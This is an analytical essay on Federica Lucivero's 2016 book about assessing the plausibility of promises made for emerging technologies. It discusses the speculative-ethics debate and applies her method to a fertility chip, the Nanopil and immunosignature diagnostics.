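# Federica Lucivero's Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies (2016)

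## The problem: judging a technology that does not yet exist

Federica Lucivero's *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies* (2016) is a philosophical monograph about how to judge a technology morally before it exists. An emerging technology is still in research or development, so people outside the laboratory know it mostly through statements about what it will do. Lucivero calls these statements expectations, and they include promises, visions and warnings. She asks when a moral judgement can rest on them, and proposes testing how plausible they are before asking whether the future they describe would be good.

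The book has eight chapters and about 200 pages. Springer published it online on 13 November 2015 and in hardcover ten days later, with a 2016 copyright date, as volume 15 of its International Library of Ethics, Law and Technology. The first two chapters set out the problem and the method. The next three apply the method to the Nanopil, a device that a patient would swallow to screen for intestinal cancer. The last three apply it to a second diagnostic technology, immunosignatures, then describe its use in workshops with the scientists and engineers, and finally discuss what the work contributes to ethics and policy.

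The book began as a doctorate at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, which Lucivero defended on 19 July 2012. The Dutch graduate school WTMC lists the project as *Molecular diagnostics* (2012), with the subtitle "Towards a realistic form of ethical technology assessment". While a doctoral candidate, she told Lombard in *Ethics is her reigning ethos*, a profile for the Twente campus paper, that she was working with scientists in Arizona and with engineers at Twente who build laboratories on a chip. Devices from both groups appear in the book. A forerunner of its argument was published in *Assessing Expectations* (2011), by Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, and Lucivero thanks both co-authors in the book's acknowledgements for their support during the drafting.

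### Why assess early, and why it is hard

The usual statement of the difficulty comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about or foresee them and can still change the technology, and these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that as a technology spreads, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and experience gradually shows which controls would be worth having. By then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed, and they obstruct those controls. Genus and Stirling return to the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* because of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

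Lucivero uses the word processor as an example. WordPerfect 1.0 appeared in 1982. She asks whether thinking about its effects on writing would have led to hardware and software that spared people repetitive strain injury, and whether such thinking was possible then. She leaves both questions open because nobody can go back and test them, and asks instead what this kind of thinking could do for technologies now in the laboratory.

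Ethicists have two reasons not to wait until a technology exists before assessing it. The first, which Lucivero gave the campus paper, is the hope of steering the technology. The book gives a better one, which holds even if nobody ever manages to steer anything. Expectations about a technology already affect what people do. Because of them, politicians vote for research money, health-care managers reorganise services, researchers choose what to work on, and patients turn down one treatment in the hope of another. A view about whether some future test would be a good thing is therefore also a view about this year's budget, which will be set whether or not ethicists have assessed the test.

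### Two traditions and what each lacks

Technology assessment (TA) is the policy practice of studying a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it. It started in the United States in the 1960s, with issues such as supersonic aircraft and pollution. At first, experts in science, technology and economics wrote reports that policy makers used. Later, the view spread that citizens should have a say because technology plays so large a part in their lives. The Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences where lay people could question experts. In the Netherlands, the national TA office's mission put more weight on supporting public debate after an evaluation in 1993, and the office became the Rathenau Institute in 1994. Another variant, constructive TA, assessed technologies while engineers were still making design choices, and drew on sociological research into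 how technologies and societies shape each other.

According to Lucivero, the widening did not bring much open discussion of values. This is odd, because assessing something involves valuing it. She traces the verb "assess" to the Latin for the sitting position of judges who estimated property for tax. The comparison is apt, because nobody can say what a thing is worth without a standard. When a TA report calls a technology desirable, the standard may be economic growth, health, the environment or everyday convenience, and a technology may do well by one standard and badly by another. Yet many TA exercises did not state which standard they used, and practitioners left arguments about right and wrong to ethics.

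Critics call this TA's normative deficit. In *Beyond checklists*, Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek similarly complain that TA organisations in Europe and the United States examined quantifiable risks to safety, health or the environment and largely ignored the ethical implications. Including citizens does not fix this by itself, because a panel can debate a device's risks without anyone asking who decided that the debate should be about risk.

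Ethicists who assessed new technologies had the opposite problem. They discussed values openly but knew too little about the technologies and about the clinics and homes where they would be used. Critics call this a technological and sociological deficit. The tradition that Lucivero calls institutional ethics grew out of the rules for medical research on human subjects, first the Nuremberg Code and then the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki. It spread to new technologies through bodies such as the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. From the Human Genome Project onwards, funders also paid for research into the ethical, legal and social implications of the science they supported.

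The European Group's opinion on nanomedicine is an example. According to Ferrari's summary in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (2010), the group held that the new devices raised questions already present in earlier debates, such as privacy, autonomy, the cost to social security and unequal access. These questions are fair, but a committee could list them without knowing how any particular device worked or who would use it.

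This ignorance is harmful because an ethicist who cannot check a technical claim will tend to accept it, which lends it weight. The sociologists Adam Hedgecoe and Paul Martin found that bioethicists who debated the future problems of pharmacogenetics, the attempt to fit drugs to patients' genes, were helping to create the field's visions and mobilise resources for it.

Both portraits are broad, and Lucivero acknowledges that some people in technology assessment had already made room for moral argument. Her narrower complaint is that these attempts to join knowledge of society to discussion of values gave too little attention to the fact that the technology did not yet exist.

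### The dispute over speculative ethics

The lack of an existing technology to judge had meanwhile caused a quarrel among people who wrote about the ethics of nanotechnology, the study and control of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer, warned that the ethics was falling behind the fast-moving science. Many ethicists responded, and within six years they had their own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, thought much of this work was misguided.

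In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how a sentence can start with an improbable condition and end with a demand for action that ignores the condition, which he calls "foreshortening the conditional." For example, it might say that if it should be possible to connect brains directly to machines, then machines that read minds will threaten our privacy, and we had better prepare.

Nordmann takes his example from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. According to the minutes, immobilised patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits (five letters) a minute four years later, and "a similar rate of progress" might bring communication at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Whether it would depends on what a similar rate means. If the speed rises by the same amount each year, it reaches about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some twenty letters. If it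 multiplies by twenty every four years, it overtakes ordinary speech (roughly 6,000 bits a minute, at the same eight bits to the letter) around 2013. The date in the minutes instead fits a doubling about every two years, which is the rate of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Nordmann suspected that the minutes implicitly used Moore's law as their standard, although nobody had shown that it applied in this field.

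Nordmann had another objection, which applied whichever curve was chosen. The patients spelled out words on a screen by concentrating, and doing that faster would still be controlling a device. A thought has content and meaning, and he denied that any existing trend led from controlling a device to the speech-like communication of thoughts.

A loose "if" matters partly because it makes a remote possibility look like foresight. Nordmann's more practical objection is that ethical concern is scarce and people were wasting it. Ethicists worried about machines that read the brain while doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, which eases tremors and severe depression and can alter mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann also argued that nobody can intelligibly imagine human beings enhanced as whole persons, rather than one trait at a time, but that argument has little bearing on a cancer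 test.

Nordmann's list of foreshortened conditionals includes one about diagnostic laboratories on a chip, the specialty of the Nanopil's makers: if such tests become standard practice, more people will learn that they have an untreatable disease. He remarked that people who raise this worry flatter the researchers by assuming that their tests will work.

Nordmann and Rip (2009) made the same point more forcefully in *Mind the gap revisited*. (Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy, was at Twente, Lucivero's university.) They argued that more data are of little use to a doctor who cannot connect them causally with a disease, so ethicists should find out whether there will be a diagnosis before they discuss diagnosis without cure. They called for "reality checks" on such promises and open discussion of their quality, and observed that hardly anyone had an incentive to provide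 either. They also wanted ethicists to stop treating nanotechnology as a single technology, since antibacterial surfaces and regenerative medicine raise different questions.

Those who favoured speculation replied that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than meeting a disruptive technology unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that attention given to mind-reading is taken away from subjects such as the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals and which few nanoethicists had examined. This is hard to fault as an argument about proportion, but it provides no way to recognise which promises deserve attention. Nordmann still accepted imagined futures in philosophical thought experiments, where nobody has to believe them, and he recommended close scrutiny of the visions behind research already under way.

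The main defence of exploratory work came from Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology. He conceded that anyone who reflects on a speculative future must first clarify what sort of knowledge, if any, supports it, and that such reflection is never applied ethics because it cannot tell people what to do. He still saw a place for it as what he calls explorative philosophy, which examines what the visions mean, what picture of human beings they contain and how much anyone can know about them. According to Ferrari, Grunwald wanted this inquiry to accompany research because visions have real consequences, worst cases call for preparation, and people learn something about themselves by examining visions. Michelfelder (2011), thinking mainly of computing, added in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* that speculation lets people voice questions and notice values they would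 otherwise miss.

The two camps disagreed less than their tone suggests. Grunwald rejected the phrase "reality check" as misleading, but Lucivero and colleagues point out that he accepted that ethicists need criteria and procedures for telling mere speculation from more plausible futures. Nordmann and Rip wanted these too. Neither side had worked out the criteria in any detail, and Lucivero set out to do so.

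Lucivero could not judge an emerging technology by checking promises about it against the facts. She and her colleagues give two reasons. First, whether an expectation is true becomes clear only in hindsight, if ever, and by then the technology is hard to change, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. Second, promoters promise not only that a device will work, but also that patients and doctors will use it and that it will make life better. Findings about technical feasibility cannot settle those last two claims.

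The book's preface illustrates the problem with an everyday example, in which Lucivero says she expects to finish her book in a few months. She believes this because she has written enough chapters, but she also wants it to be true and may be saying it to get her editor ready. It would be a mistake to take the remark as a plain description of the manuscript, yet the editor may have little else to go on. Promises about emerging technologies mix belief, interest and persuasion in the same way. Philosophers cannot treat them as descriptions of how things are, but they cannot do without them either. So before anyone asks whether a new technology would be good, Lucivero has to ask how we can make expectations a sound enough basis for moral judgement.

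## Plausibility before desirability: the three-step method

Lucivero wants ethicists to ask whether a promise about a new technology is plausible before they ask whether the promised result is desirable. Similarly, an editor whose author promises a book in a few months should ask how many chapters exist before considering how well it will sell.

Lucivero argues that early judgement of a technology has to start from expectations, which are not plain descriptions of fact because people voice them with mixed motives. Expectations also contain values, which often go unstated. For example, a promise of home testing assumes that people are better off testing themselves at home. She adds that philosophers who study technologies in use have found that devices often do much more than their makers intended, or something quite different, and that people's values shift along with the devices. An ethicist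 who approves of the values in a promise may therefore be approving of something the device will never bring about. Lucivero concludes that ethicists should first ask how plausible it is that the technology will realise those values.

The premises give a good reason to examine plausibility, but a weaker reason to examine it first. Nordmann had argued for the opposite order before the book came out.

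### What promises set in motion

The premise about mixed motives comes from the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how statements about the future affect research and investment. Scientists make broad promises to win money and support. Once a promise is on the agenda, firms, hospitals and laboratories take up roles around it, as van Merkerk and Robinson (2006) described for lab-on-a-chip technology. They come to rely on one another, so the hope becomes an obligation that is harder to drop as more people commit to it. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, calls this effect performative, meaning that people help create a field by voicing expectations about it.

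Lucivero's example is the Human Genome Project. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American effort, wrote that reading a person's DNA might predict disease, and that the project had already led to policy options for lawmakers who wanted to ban genetic discrimination. In 2006 Janssens and Khoury simulated tests that combine many genes, and found that the tests put most people's risk of disease only slightly above or below average. Policy makers had acted on this promise years before anyone knew how well such tests would predict common diseases.

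### What "plausible" means

If nobody can yet check whether an expectation is true, ethicists need another way to tell good expectations from bad ones. Lucivero and colleagues take one from rhetoric, the study of persuasion. A statement is plausible in a given context if a particular audience can make sense of it and finds it credible. Assessing plausibility therefore means finding out how people constructed an expectation and why listeners with a certain background believe it or not. The audience can matter a lot. Cynthia Selin, a foresight researcher at Arizona State University, found in 2007 that nanoscientists knew when to invoke K. Eric Drexler's visions of molecular machines and when to dismiss them as science fiction.

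Other writers tie plausibility more closely to facts about the world. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2* (2013), places it in a series that runs from what is logically possible to what is real. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible, because it breaks no law of nature, but technically impossible, because nobody could build one. A hydrogen economy is technically possible, but it is not feasible as long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than it yields. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as the past shows, but nobody today would find them a plausible form of public transport. For Nordmann, a scenario is plausible if it is feasible and we can imagine it easily enough that it would not greatly surprise us. It can be called more or less probable only when someone can measure its chances, even informally.

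Nordmann's definition of plausibility excludes unfeasible devices, while Lucivero's allows them if the audience is newspaper readers who have no means of knowing better. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) says a scenario must have enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". *Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña López, 2019) reports that scholars have not agreed on what the word means or how to apply it.

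The line between plausibility and probability is disputed. Ramírez and Selin (2014) aim to soften it in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, and Lucivero notes their finding that English speakers in some periods hardly distinguished the two words. She does not always distinguish them herself. Two of the three questions her preface uses to explain the last step of the method begin "how likely". The difference matters because the same outcome can seem credible to one audience and not to another, while its likelihood depends on the world.

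### The three steps, tried on a fertility chip

In February 2010 the University of Twente announced a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. According to the announcement, more than 10,000 Dutch couples a year seek help conceiving, and laboratories often have to repeat the semen test two to five times to get a reliable result. A man using the chip would see only that the test had worked, and his gynaecologist would tell him the result in person. The researchers expected the chip to reduce embarrassment, make diagnosis more reliable and lower insurers' costs.

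Lucivero and colleagues use the chip to illustrate their method. They distinguish claims about how the device works, claims about who will use it and how, and claims about the problem it will solve. These claims can fail independently, since a chip could count sperm perfectly and never be used. In the 2011 article, they call the three subjects feasibility, usability and desirability. In the book, Lucivero calls them the expected artifact, its expected use and its expected valuable effects.

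To assess the artifact, the ethicist asks what it will be able to do and under what conditions. A press release is poor evidence because it is written for readers who cannot check its claims. The ethicist asks who is speaking, to whom and with what aim, and then turns to places where researchers have to convince one another, such as scientific journals and the laboratory. In journals, researchers tend to present results as settled facts, whereas in the laboratory they are still arguing about what does not work.

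In the chip, sperm cells flow along a channel and pass under electrodes. Each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance, which produces a peak in the signal. Dividing the number of peaks by the volume of fluid gives the number of sperm per millilitre. The researcher Loes Segerink added tiny balls to the fluid to check that the chip could tell sperm from other particles, and it could. But the chip has to work with very small quantities of fluid inside a device that an untrained man can handle, and specialists disagree about how to classify semen quality. Fertility also depends on how well sperm move and on their shape, and the announcement left measuring those to further research.

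The researchers did not think the chip was accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a usable result from one measurement. An ethicist visits the laboratory to find such details because they change what she has to assess. A man with this chip would be testing himself repeatedly at home and might still have to go to the clinic. Lucivero and colleagues consider the laboratory less influenced by strategy than public communication. That is probably true, although researchers who let an ethicist in also know that she will publish.

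To assess the use of the device, the ethicist asks what would have to be true of the people and institutions around it. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued in 1992 that designers write a kind of script into an object, a set of assumptions about who will use it, where and how. When the object does not exist yet, the script is fictive, and the ethicist reconstructs it by asking practical questions. How does the man get the chip? What does he do with it, in what order and how many times? What does the gynaecologist do when he brings it in, and when does she trust the result? The answers make up what anthropologists call a thick description, a detailed account of a practice.

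The ethicist then discusses this description with people who know the practice better than the engineers do, such as gynaecologists, nurses, clinical chemists and patients, using interviews and workshops like those in constructive TA. Participants may reject part of the script, or point out that the clinic would have to reorganise its testing first. They may also see uses the designers missed. Lucivero and colleagues suggest, for example, that cattle dealers might want the chip to document a bull's fertility at a sale.

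The last step examines the claim that all this would be good. The announcement appealed to privacy, reliability and low cost, which hardly anyone opposes in general. The ethicist asks what each word means here, whether the promised benefits are consistent with one another, and whether the people involved want the same ones. Engineers may care most about accuracy, doctors about control over the result, and patients about a device they can carry. These preferences could conflict if patients claimed the freedom to skip the gynaecologist while doctors claimed responsibility for checking the test. Judging from earlier debates about new technologies, people may also disagree about other issues, for instance equal opportunities for men and women or medicine's spread into everyday life. The ethicist also considers everyday effects that a press release would leave out. A man who has to test himself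 for a month and then wait for a result may not find the device user-friendly, and his partner's feelings may affect how he uses it.

This step also covers techno-moral change, the change in moral norms and concepts that comes with a new technology. The contraceptive pill contributed to women's emancipation. Lucivero and colleagues argue that it also helped homosexuals, because much of the moral condemnation of homosexuality rested on the link between sex and procreation, which the pill broke. Cars let people escape the morals of their villages, and mobile phones changed ideas of privacy and of when a person ought to be available. Judging a future device entirely by today's morality would therefore be too conservative. The article suggests possible conflicts and changes for the chip but reports no interviews with couples or doctors. It shows how to ask the questions, but readers have to judge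 from the book's case studies whether asking them is useful.

The book adds three strategies that apply throughout. Thickening means adding detail to a vague public image until people can criticize it. Zooming in and out means examining the device's components, then the clinic and health system around it, because the plausibility of the larger vision can depend on a small fact, such as the number of repeat measurements. Situating means connecting each claim to the people who make it or hear it, and asking what they know and want.

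### Too speculative and too conservative

Lucivero and colleagues' most original claim, drawn from this analysis, is that promoters tend to speculate too much about what engineers can build and, to a lesser extent, about how people will use it, but too little about morality. They imagine a device that nobody has built, yet assume that its users will value exactly what people value now. The "reality checks" that Nordmann and Rip wanted would correct only the excess speculation, and correcting the other error takes imagination. Urueña López makes a related distinction between plausibility as a limit on scenarios and plausibility as an aid to anticipation.

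The support for this claim is historical and fairly loose. Many promised technologies never arrived, and many that did arrive changed people's morals, but the article gives no count of how often promoters make either mistake. The pattern seems right for medical devices, whose promoters have to win over today's doctors and insurers. It fits the visions of human enhancement that had provoked Nordmann less well, since some of those promised new kinds of people.

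### Whose judgement counts

Lucivero and colleagues raise the objection that, if plausibility depends on the audience, a gullible audience would make a bad promise plausible. They reply that an ethicist does not have to accept any audience's judgement at face value, because comparing audiences shows what each takes for granted. Lay people may be poor judges of engineering, engineers may know little about clinics, and both may overlook how a device could change morals. Lucivero and colleagues therefore propose broadening the discussion "horizontally", with more kinds of people and sources, and "vertically", with the history of earlier technologies, of their users and of moral change.

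I think this makes the method better, but it also changes the standard of plausibility. An engineer's objection should outweigh a newspaper reader's belief in the chip because the engineer knows more about chips, and a history of failed promises is useful because it is evidence. Plausibility then means something closer to credibility to people who have heard the relevant evidence than credibility to whichever audience is listening. This brings Lucivero nearer to Wiek and colleagues than her definition suggests, but it leaves open what to do when well-informed people still disagree.

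A well-told story can also mislead informed people. Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, argue that a narrative's aesthetic qualities are crucial to how plausible it seems. This is awkward for a method that relies on thick descriptions, because each added detail makes a scene easier to picture but is also one more thing that has to come true. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is only about 33 per cent. Thick description can safely be used to give critics specific claims to challenge, but the added detail is not a reason to believe the scenario.

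Including more participants also doesn't guarantee a better question. Von Schomberg (2011), in *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, points out that an option may look plausible only for a particular way of solving a social problem. He regards world hunger as mainly a problem of distribution, so a debate about which technology could solve it starts from the wrong question. Similarly, a workshop on the fertility chip could include every relevant profession without anyone asking whether a home test is what childless couples most need. *Making the invisible visible*, a later article that Lucivero co-wrote, acknowledges that technology assessment's faith in pluralism is itself a normative ideal. Broadening the discussion can eliminate weak promises and expose assumptions, but it cannot rank the promises that remain.

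### Plausibility in a world unlike ours

Nordmann has a more basic doubt. He distinguishes a trivial future, which is the present world continuing in time, from a non-trivial one, which differs from the present in some important way. A forecast of population growth over the next 12 months concerns a trivial future, while a claim about what the police will do once they can read minds concerns a non-trivial one. The second requires judging both whether such a world will follow ours and what would be plausible inside it, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". Arrests before the crime might be quite plausible in a world of mind-reading, but that world is not plausible, and nobody has a sound way to combine the two judgements.

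The people in that world would also have different values. Nordmann argues that we cannot judge as they would, and that judging by our own values is paternalistic. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014) he adds that people can prepare without knowing the future. Pilots practise for engine failure because engines have failed before. Trying too hard to picture the future can also distract people from the present. Policy makers who expected new science to determine the energy supply overlooked fracking, which was an old idea.

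Lucivero answers briefly in a note to her second chapter. She thinks the difficulty depends on where statements about our own world over time end and statements about a discontinuous future begin. She notes that Nordmann draws this distinction in a footnote but doesn't explore it far, and here she identifies a real gap. A fertility chip would enter existing clinics and rely on known physics, so most of the work on the artifact and its use stays within Nordmann's trivial future. That work also draws on current research and history, as he recommends.

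His criticism has more force against techno-moral change. He and Lucivero agree that values change with technology, but she concludes that ethicists should imagine the change, while he concludes that they cannot judge by the values that will follow it. The history of the pill and the telephone supports her up to a point, because it gives good reason to expect some moral change. Ethicists can use such examples to make people less certain that today's values will last, which is hardly paternalistic, but they cannot use them to forecast which change a particular device will bring.

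### Whether desirability comes back in

Nordmann would reverse Lucivero's order. He suggests treating a vision as an alternative world, like a utopia in a traveller's tale, and asking whether we want it regardless of whether it is possible or plausible. This saves work, since we can reject an undesirable future without studying the technology in a laboratory. But many visions are too vague to accept or reject. Private testing at home sounds attractive, but it may turn out to mean a month of repeated tests followed by a visit to the clinic, which may not. We have to assess the vision's plausibility to discover this.

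Lucivero does not keep strictly to her own order. She proposed to postpone the question of desirability, but one of the three questions in her last step is to what extent the values in a vision are desirable. The 2011 article suggests a solution, in which the ethicist examines whether audiences with different moral views would accept the claim that a device is good, without deciding whether they are right. The ethicist could report, for example, that doctors and patients disagree about who should control a test result.

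That reading only partly justifies putting plausibility before desirability. An ethicist who thinks a partner's feelings worth mentioning, or calls two benefits inconsistent, is already judging what matters. Values therefore enter the analysis well before the end, and Lucivero can reasonably postpone only the verdict. She leaves that to democratic deliberation, in which the participants would at least know what kind of device they were arguing about.

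## The method applied: the Nanopil and immunosignatures

Lucivero tries her method on two tests whose developers hoped to find disease before a person feels ill. The first, the Nanopil, would test for bowel cancer inside the gut and send the result to a receiver outside the body. Between 2009 and 2011, television programmes, newspapers, magazines and a children's book presented it to the public. According to Nanowerk (2009), the characters in the children's book visit a hospital where the oncologist Bob Pinedo is developing the pill with Albert van den Berg of the University of Twente.

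Van den Berg argued publicly for the pill. The Dutch health authorities had advised screening people over 50 by colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel. He called this painful, a "logistical nightmare", and fruitless in 95 per cent of cases. He wanted a simple first test instead. A faeces test already existed, but he expected the pill to be much more patient-friendly.

### What the pill would have to do

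De's 2013 Twente doctoral thesis, *Silicon nanowire based hypermethylated DNA detection for early colorectal cancer detection*, describes the plan for the Nanopil. The pill would collect fluid as it travels down the intestine and test the fluid for loose fragments of hypermethylated DNA, which carries extra chemical tags called methyl groups at certain places. These fragments would also have a gene sequence specific to bowel cancer.

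Lucivero interviewed the developers and watched them work in their laboratory. She examined alternative designs, the components, and the conditions under which the pill would function, which allowed her to rule out some scenarios as implausible and add detail to the rest. De's thesis indicates how much more advanced the pill was in its public image than in the laboratory. Four years after the children's book, De spent a whole doctorate on one component, the automated small-scale test for the DNA. That test would then have to work in gut fluid, inside a pill, with nobody there to repeat it if it failed.

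Some of the detail appears in three fictional vignettes that Lucivero based on her analysis and included in *Scenarios as "Grounded Explorations"* (2016), the book's seventh chapter. In them, users drink litres of laxative so that the pill can work, wear a belt that receives its signal, and keep a mobile phone close by. These details were assumptions about an unfinished device, but they make it much easier to question the promise of a friendlier test.

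### Three people and a pill

In the second step, Lucivero compared the designers' fictive script (how they pictured the pill being used) with the script built into the object and with the expectations of others involved. The first two can easily differ. A designer may imagine someone swallowing a pill and getting on with her day, when the laxative would actually keep her at home.

This happens to Nya, the 22-year-old in the first vignette, who has to start screening early because bowel cancer runs in her father's family. Her mother says the pill is simpler and cleaner than the old test, for which people smeared stool on a card. Nya, who feels sick and has missed a trip to the cinema, would rather use the card, which takes a minute. She refuses to finish the laxative and says that if the pill then fails, the doctors will think she is fine and leave her alone.

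In the second vignette, Mr Watson, who is over 50 and has had abdominal pains, swallows the pill on the day he looks after his children. The result has not arrived when he has to collect them from school. He feels another pain as he drives, his phone vibrates, and he hits the car in front. The instructions had said he could take the test anywhere. He asks the policeman how anyone can watch the road when their health is at stake.

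The third patient, Mr Smit, has advanced cancer. He took the pill two years earlier, heard nothing, and assumed he was healthy. His doctor finds no result on file and cannot tell whether the fault lies with the pill, the network, Mr Smit or himself. But he tells Mr Smit that people in the programme are expected to monitor their own health, and accuses him of negligence.

These scenes show why Lucivero questioned the promoters' appeals to autonomy, care, comfort and efficiency. Whether the Nanopil is more comfortable depends on what it replaces. It spares people the camera, but if it requires a day of laxatives, it is hard to call it more comfortable than a stool card. Mr Watson is free to test himself anywhere, but the same autonomy means that Mr Smit gets the blame when no message comes. He had thought that being in a screening programme meant somebody was taking care of him. The pill might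 make screening more efficient by reducing colonoscopies, but Mr Smit's doctor already has trouble keeping track of all the home tests.

Lucivero concludes that general claims about the pill's benefits rely on a superficial rhetoric of shared values. She also argues that design choices have moral content, and the missing message is a good example. If the pill reports only when it finds cancer, no message is supposed to mean good health, but a broken pill would send no message either. If it reports every result, a missing message means that something went wrong, and somebody has to follow it up. An engineer who chooses between these designs helps decide whether that duty falls on Mr Smit or on the people who sent him the pill.

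### How an immunosignature works

The second technology, the immunosignature, comes from the Center for Innovations in Medicine at Arizona State University. It records how the whole mixture of antibodies in a person's blood sticks to a chip covered with peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose sequences are nearly random. Most antibody tests, by contrast, look for the immune system's response to a particular disease.

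*Modeling the sequence dependence of differential antibody binding in the immune response* (Chowdhury, Taguchi and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure. A laboratory puts diluted serum, the liquid part of blood, on the chip and then adds a fluorescent antibody that attaches to the human antibodies. A scanner measures the brightness at each peptide. Researchers then statistically compare the patterns of people with a known disease with those of people without it, and build a program that can classify new samples.

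Surprisingly, this works even though the chip will almost never include the exact target of a given antibody. Antibodies also stick, more weakly, to many other sequences, and the pattern of this weak binding differs between diseases. A chip with about 100,000 peptides contains only about one in every 100 million possible sequences of ten amino acids.

The inventors disagreed about their first results, according to ASU News' *Shaking up the health-care status quo* (2016). In 2006 Stephen Johnston and Neal Woodbury compared a test subject with a control on a chip with 4,000 peptides. Differences in just two spots convinced Johnston to carry on. Woodbury thought the picture could mean anything, and later said he would probably have judged it insufficient if the decision had been his. His doubt was reasonable, because even if each spot had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing by accident,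 about four of the 4,000 would. Johnston was right that there was a signal, but the two experts had looked at the same chip and disagreed about whether the project was plausible.

### A world without patients

HealthTell, the company Johnston and Woodbury founded to make the chips, had the motto "A world without patients". In the book's sixth chapter, *Expecting Diagnostics, Diagnosing Expectations*, Lucivero asks how the developers made such a large claim plausible and how anyone could assess it.

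Lucivero follows the same steps for immunosignatures, but she examines a research project and its context of use, whereas for the Nanopil she began with a future artifact. This suits the chip, which binds any antibody and could serve many different tests, so there was no one finished device to reconstruct. The chip also had two envisioned uses. In the long-term vision, healthy people would check their own signatures regularly and, ideally, manage without doctors. The developers expected doctors to use the chip first, to diagnose patients who already had symptoms.

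Evidence for the second use is weak evidence for the first, because telling known diseases apart is a different task from finding one ill person in a healthy population. ASU News wrote in 2016 that HealthTell could distinguish 15 diseases and had tested the chip on more than 1,500 people with 95 per cent accuracy. If the test were right 95 per cent of the time about ill and healthy people alike, and one person in a group of 1,000 had a certain cancer, it would probably find that person and falsely alarm about 50 others. Cost is another obstacle. The company thought it had to lower the price to $100 a test just to enter the market, and at that price weekly monitoring would cost $5,200 per person a year.

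Lucivero's advice to ask who is speaking also applies to the scientific articles. *Comparative study of classification algorithms for immunosignaturing data* (Kukreja, Johnston and Stafford, 2012) discloses under competing interests that Johnston co-founded HealthTell, which owned the patent. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the people who knew the chip best also had the most to gain if others believed in it.

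The motto is ambiguous. It may describe a world where nobody becomes seriously ill, or one where ill people no longer depend on doctors. It may also describe a world where nobody is a patient because everybody is under permanent observation, though the promoters presumably did not intend this. These worlds are not equally desirable, and evidence about the chip's accuracy cannot show which one the company was promising.

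### Two workshops with the developers

Lucivero then took her findings back to the laboratories in two pilot workshops. She wanted to prompt the developers' moral imagination with stories grounded in her analysis that still let them explore how values might change. For the Nanopil she used the three vignettes. The vignette format came from a project funded by a Dutch programme for public dialogue on nanotechnology, and the Rathenau Institute later used it in debates on synthetic biology with political youth organisations.

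For immunosignatures she wrote two longer scenarios, both starting from the real situation and running into the 2020s. The first follows the vision of people managing their own health. In 2013 the Arizona researchers begin giving free immunosignatures to users of PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share information about their illnesses. Users compare their pictures, feel empowered and help each other stop smoking, although the researchers still don't know exactly what the pictures mean. Then a 19-year-old, Sally Meine, falls into a coma from malnutrition after eating only fruit to see how her signature would change. Her parents sue, and regulators restrict the release of signatures to patients, but politicians agree to store everyone's medical histories and sample results online for research.

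By 2023 California offers poorer residents public health insurance if they test themselves every week. One of them, Francis Caine, ignores a message telling her to visit a clinic because she feels well. A year later doctors find cancer, and she has to pay for her surgery. A neighbour says she had her chance to be proactive. Patient advocates reply that institutions are shifting their responsibility onto people who need guidance.

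The second scenario follows the vision that keeps doctors in charge. It begins with valley fever, a lung disease caused by a soil fungus and common in Arizona. The American Medical Association lists an immunosignature test for it in 2013, and many patients get treatment sooner. But one man's doctor treats him for valley fever for a year while his lung cancer grows. An ethics body says doctors earn fees from the tests and neglect to examine patients properly. The doctors answer that they have 20 minutes per patient and spend their time learning to interpret new tests. Later, the Cleveland Clinic sends cancer patients a kit every three months to check at home whether the disease has returned. George Carter learns that his tumour is growing, is too afraid of another operation to act, and dies at home. The hospital had advised him to get in touch but did not follow up, and says it was respecting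 his autonomy.

In the stories of Caine and Carter, the test works, and the trouble comes from what people then owe each other. Caine's neighbour treats weekly monitoring as a duty to other taxpayers, a norm that hardly anyone could have held before the test existed. These scenes are the book's best illustration of Lucivero's claim that promoters imagine new devices but assume that morals will stay the same. Because the scenes are invented, they cannot show that people would really come to think this way.

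Lucivero presents the workshops as showing both the opportunities and the limits of such stories. In her acknowledgements, she praises the developers' patience and enthusiasm in her interviews and activities, so busy scientists were at least willing to take part. Pilots of this kind are poorly suited to showing whether the discussions changed any design. They also cannot show whether vignettes work better than scenarios, because each group had its own material, and Lucivero notes that the visions, the participants' disciplines and Dutch and American ways of handling ethical issues differed as well. Because the participants were the people building the devices, they could rethink their own assumptions but could not speak for Nya or Francis Caine.

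### What became of the two devices

There is no sign that the Nanopil ever reached patients. Van Der Veen reported in *Developing a urine test for various types of cancer* (February 2018) that a urine test would be based on the technology behind van den Berg and Pinedo's idea. A new company, NanoMed Diagnostics, would develop the test with researchers from Twente and a university hospital in Amsterdam. They planned to look for hypermethylated DNA from bladder, cervical, lung and colon cancer, and expected validated tests in about four years.

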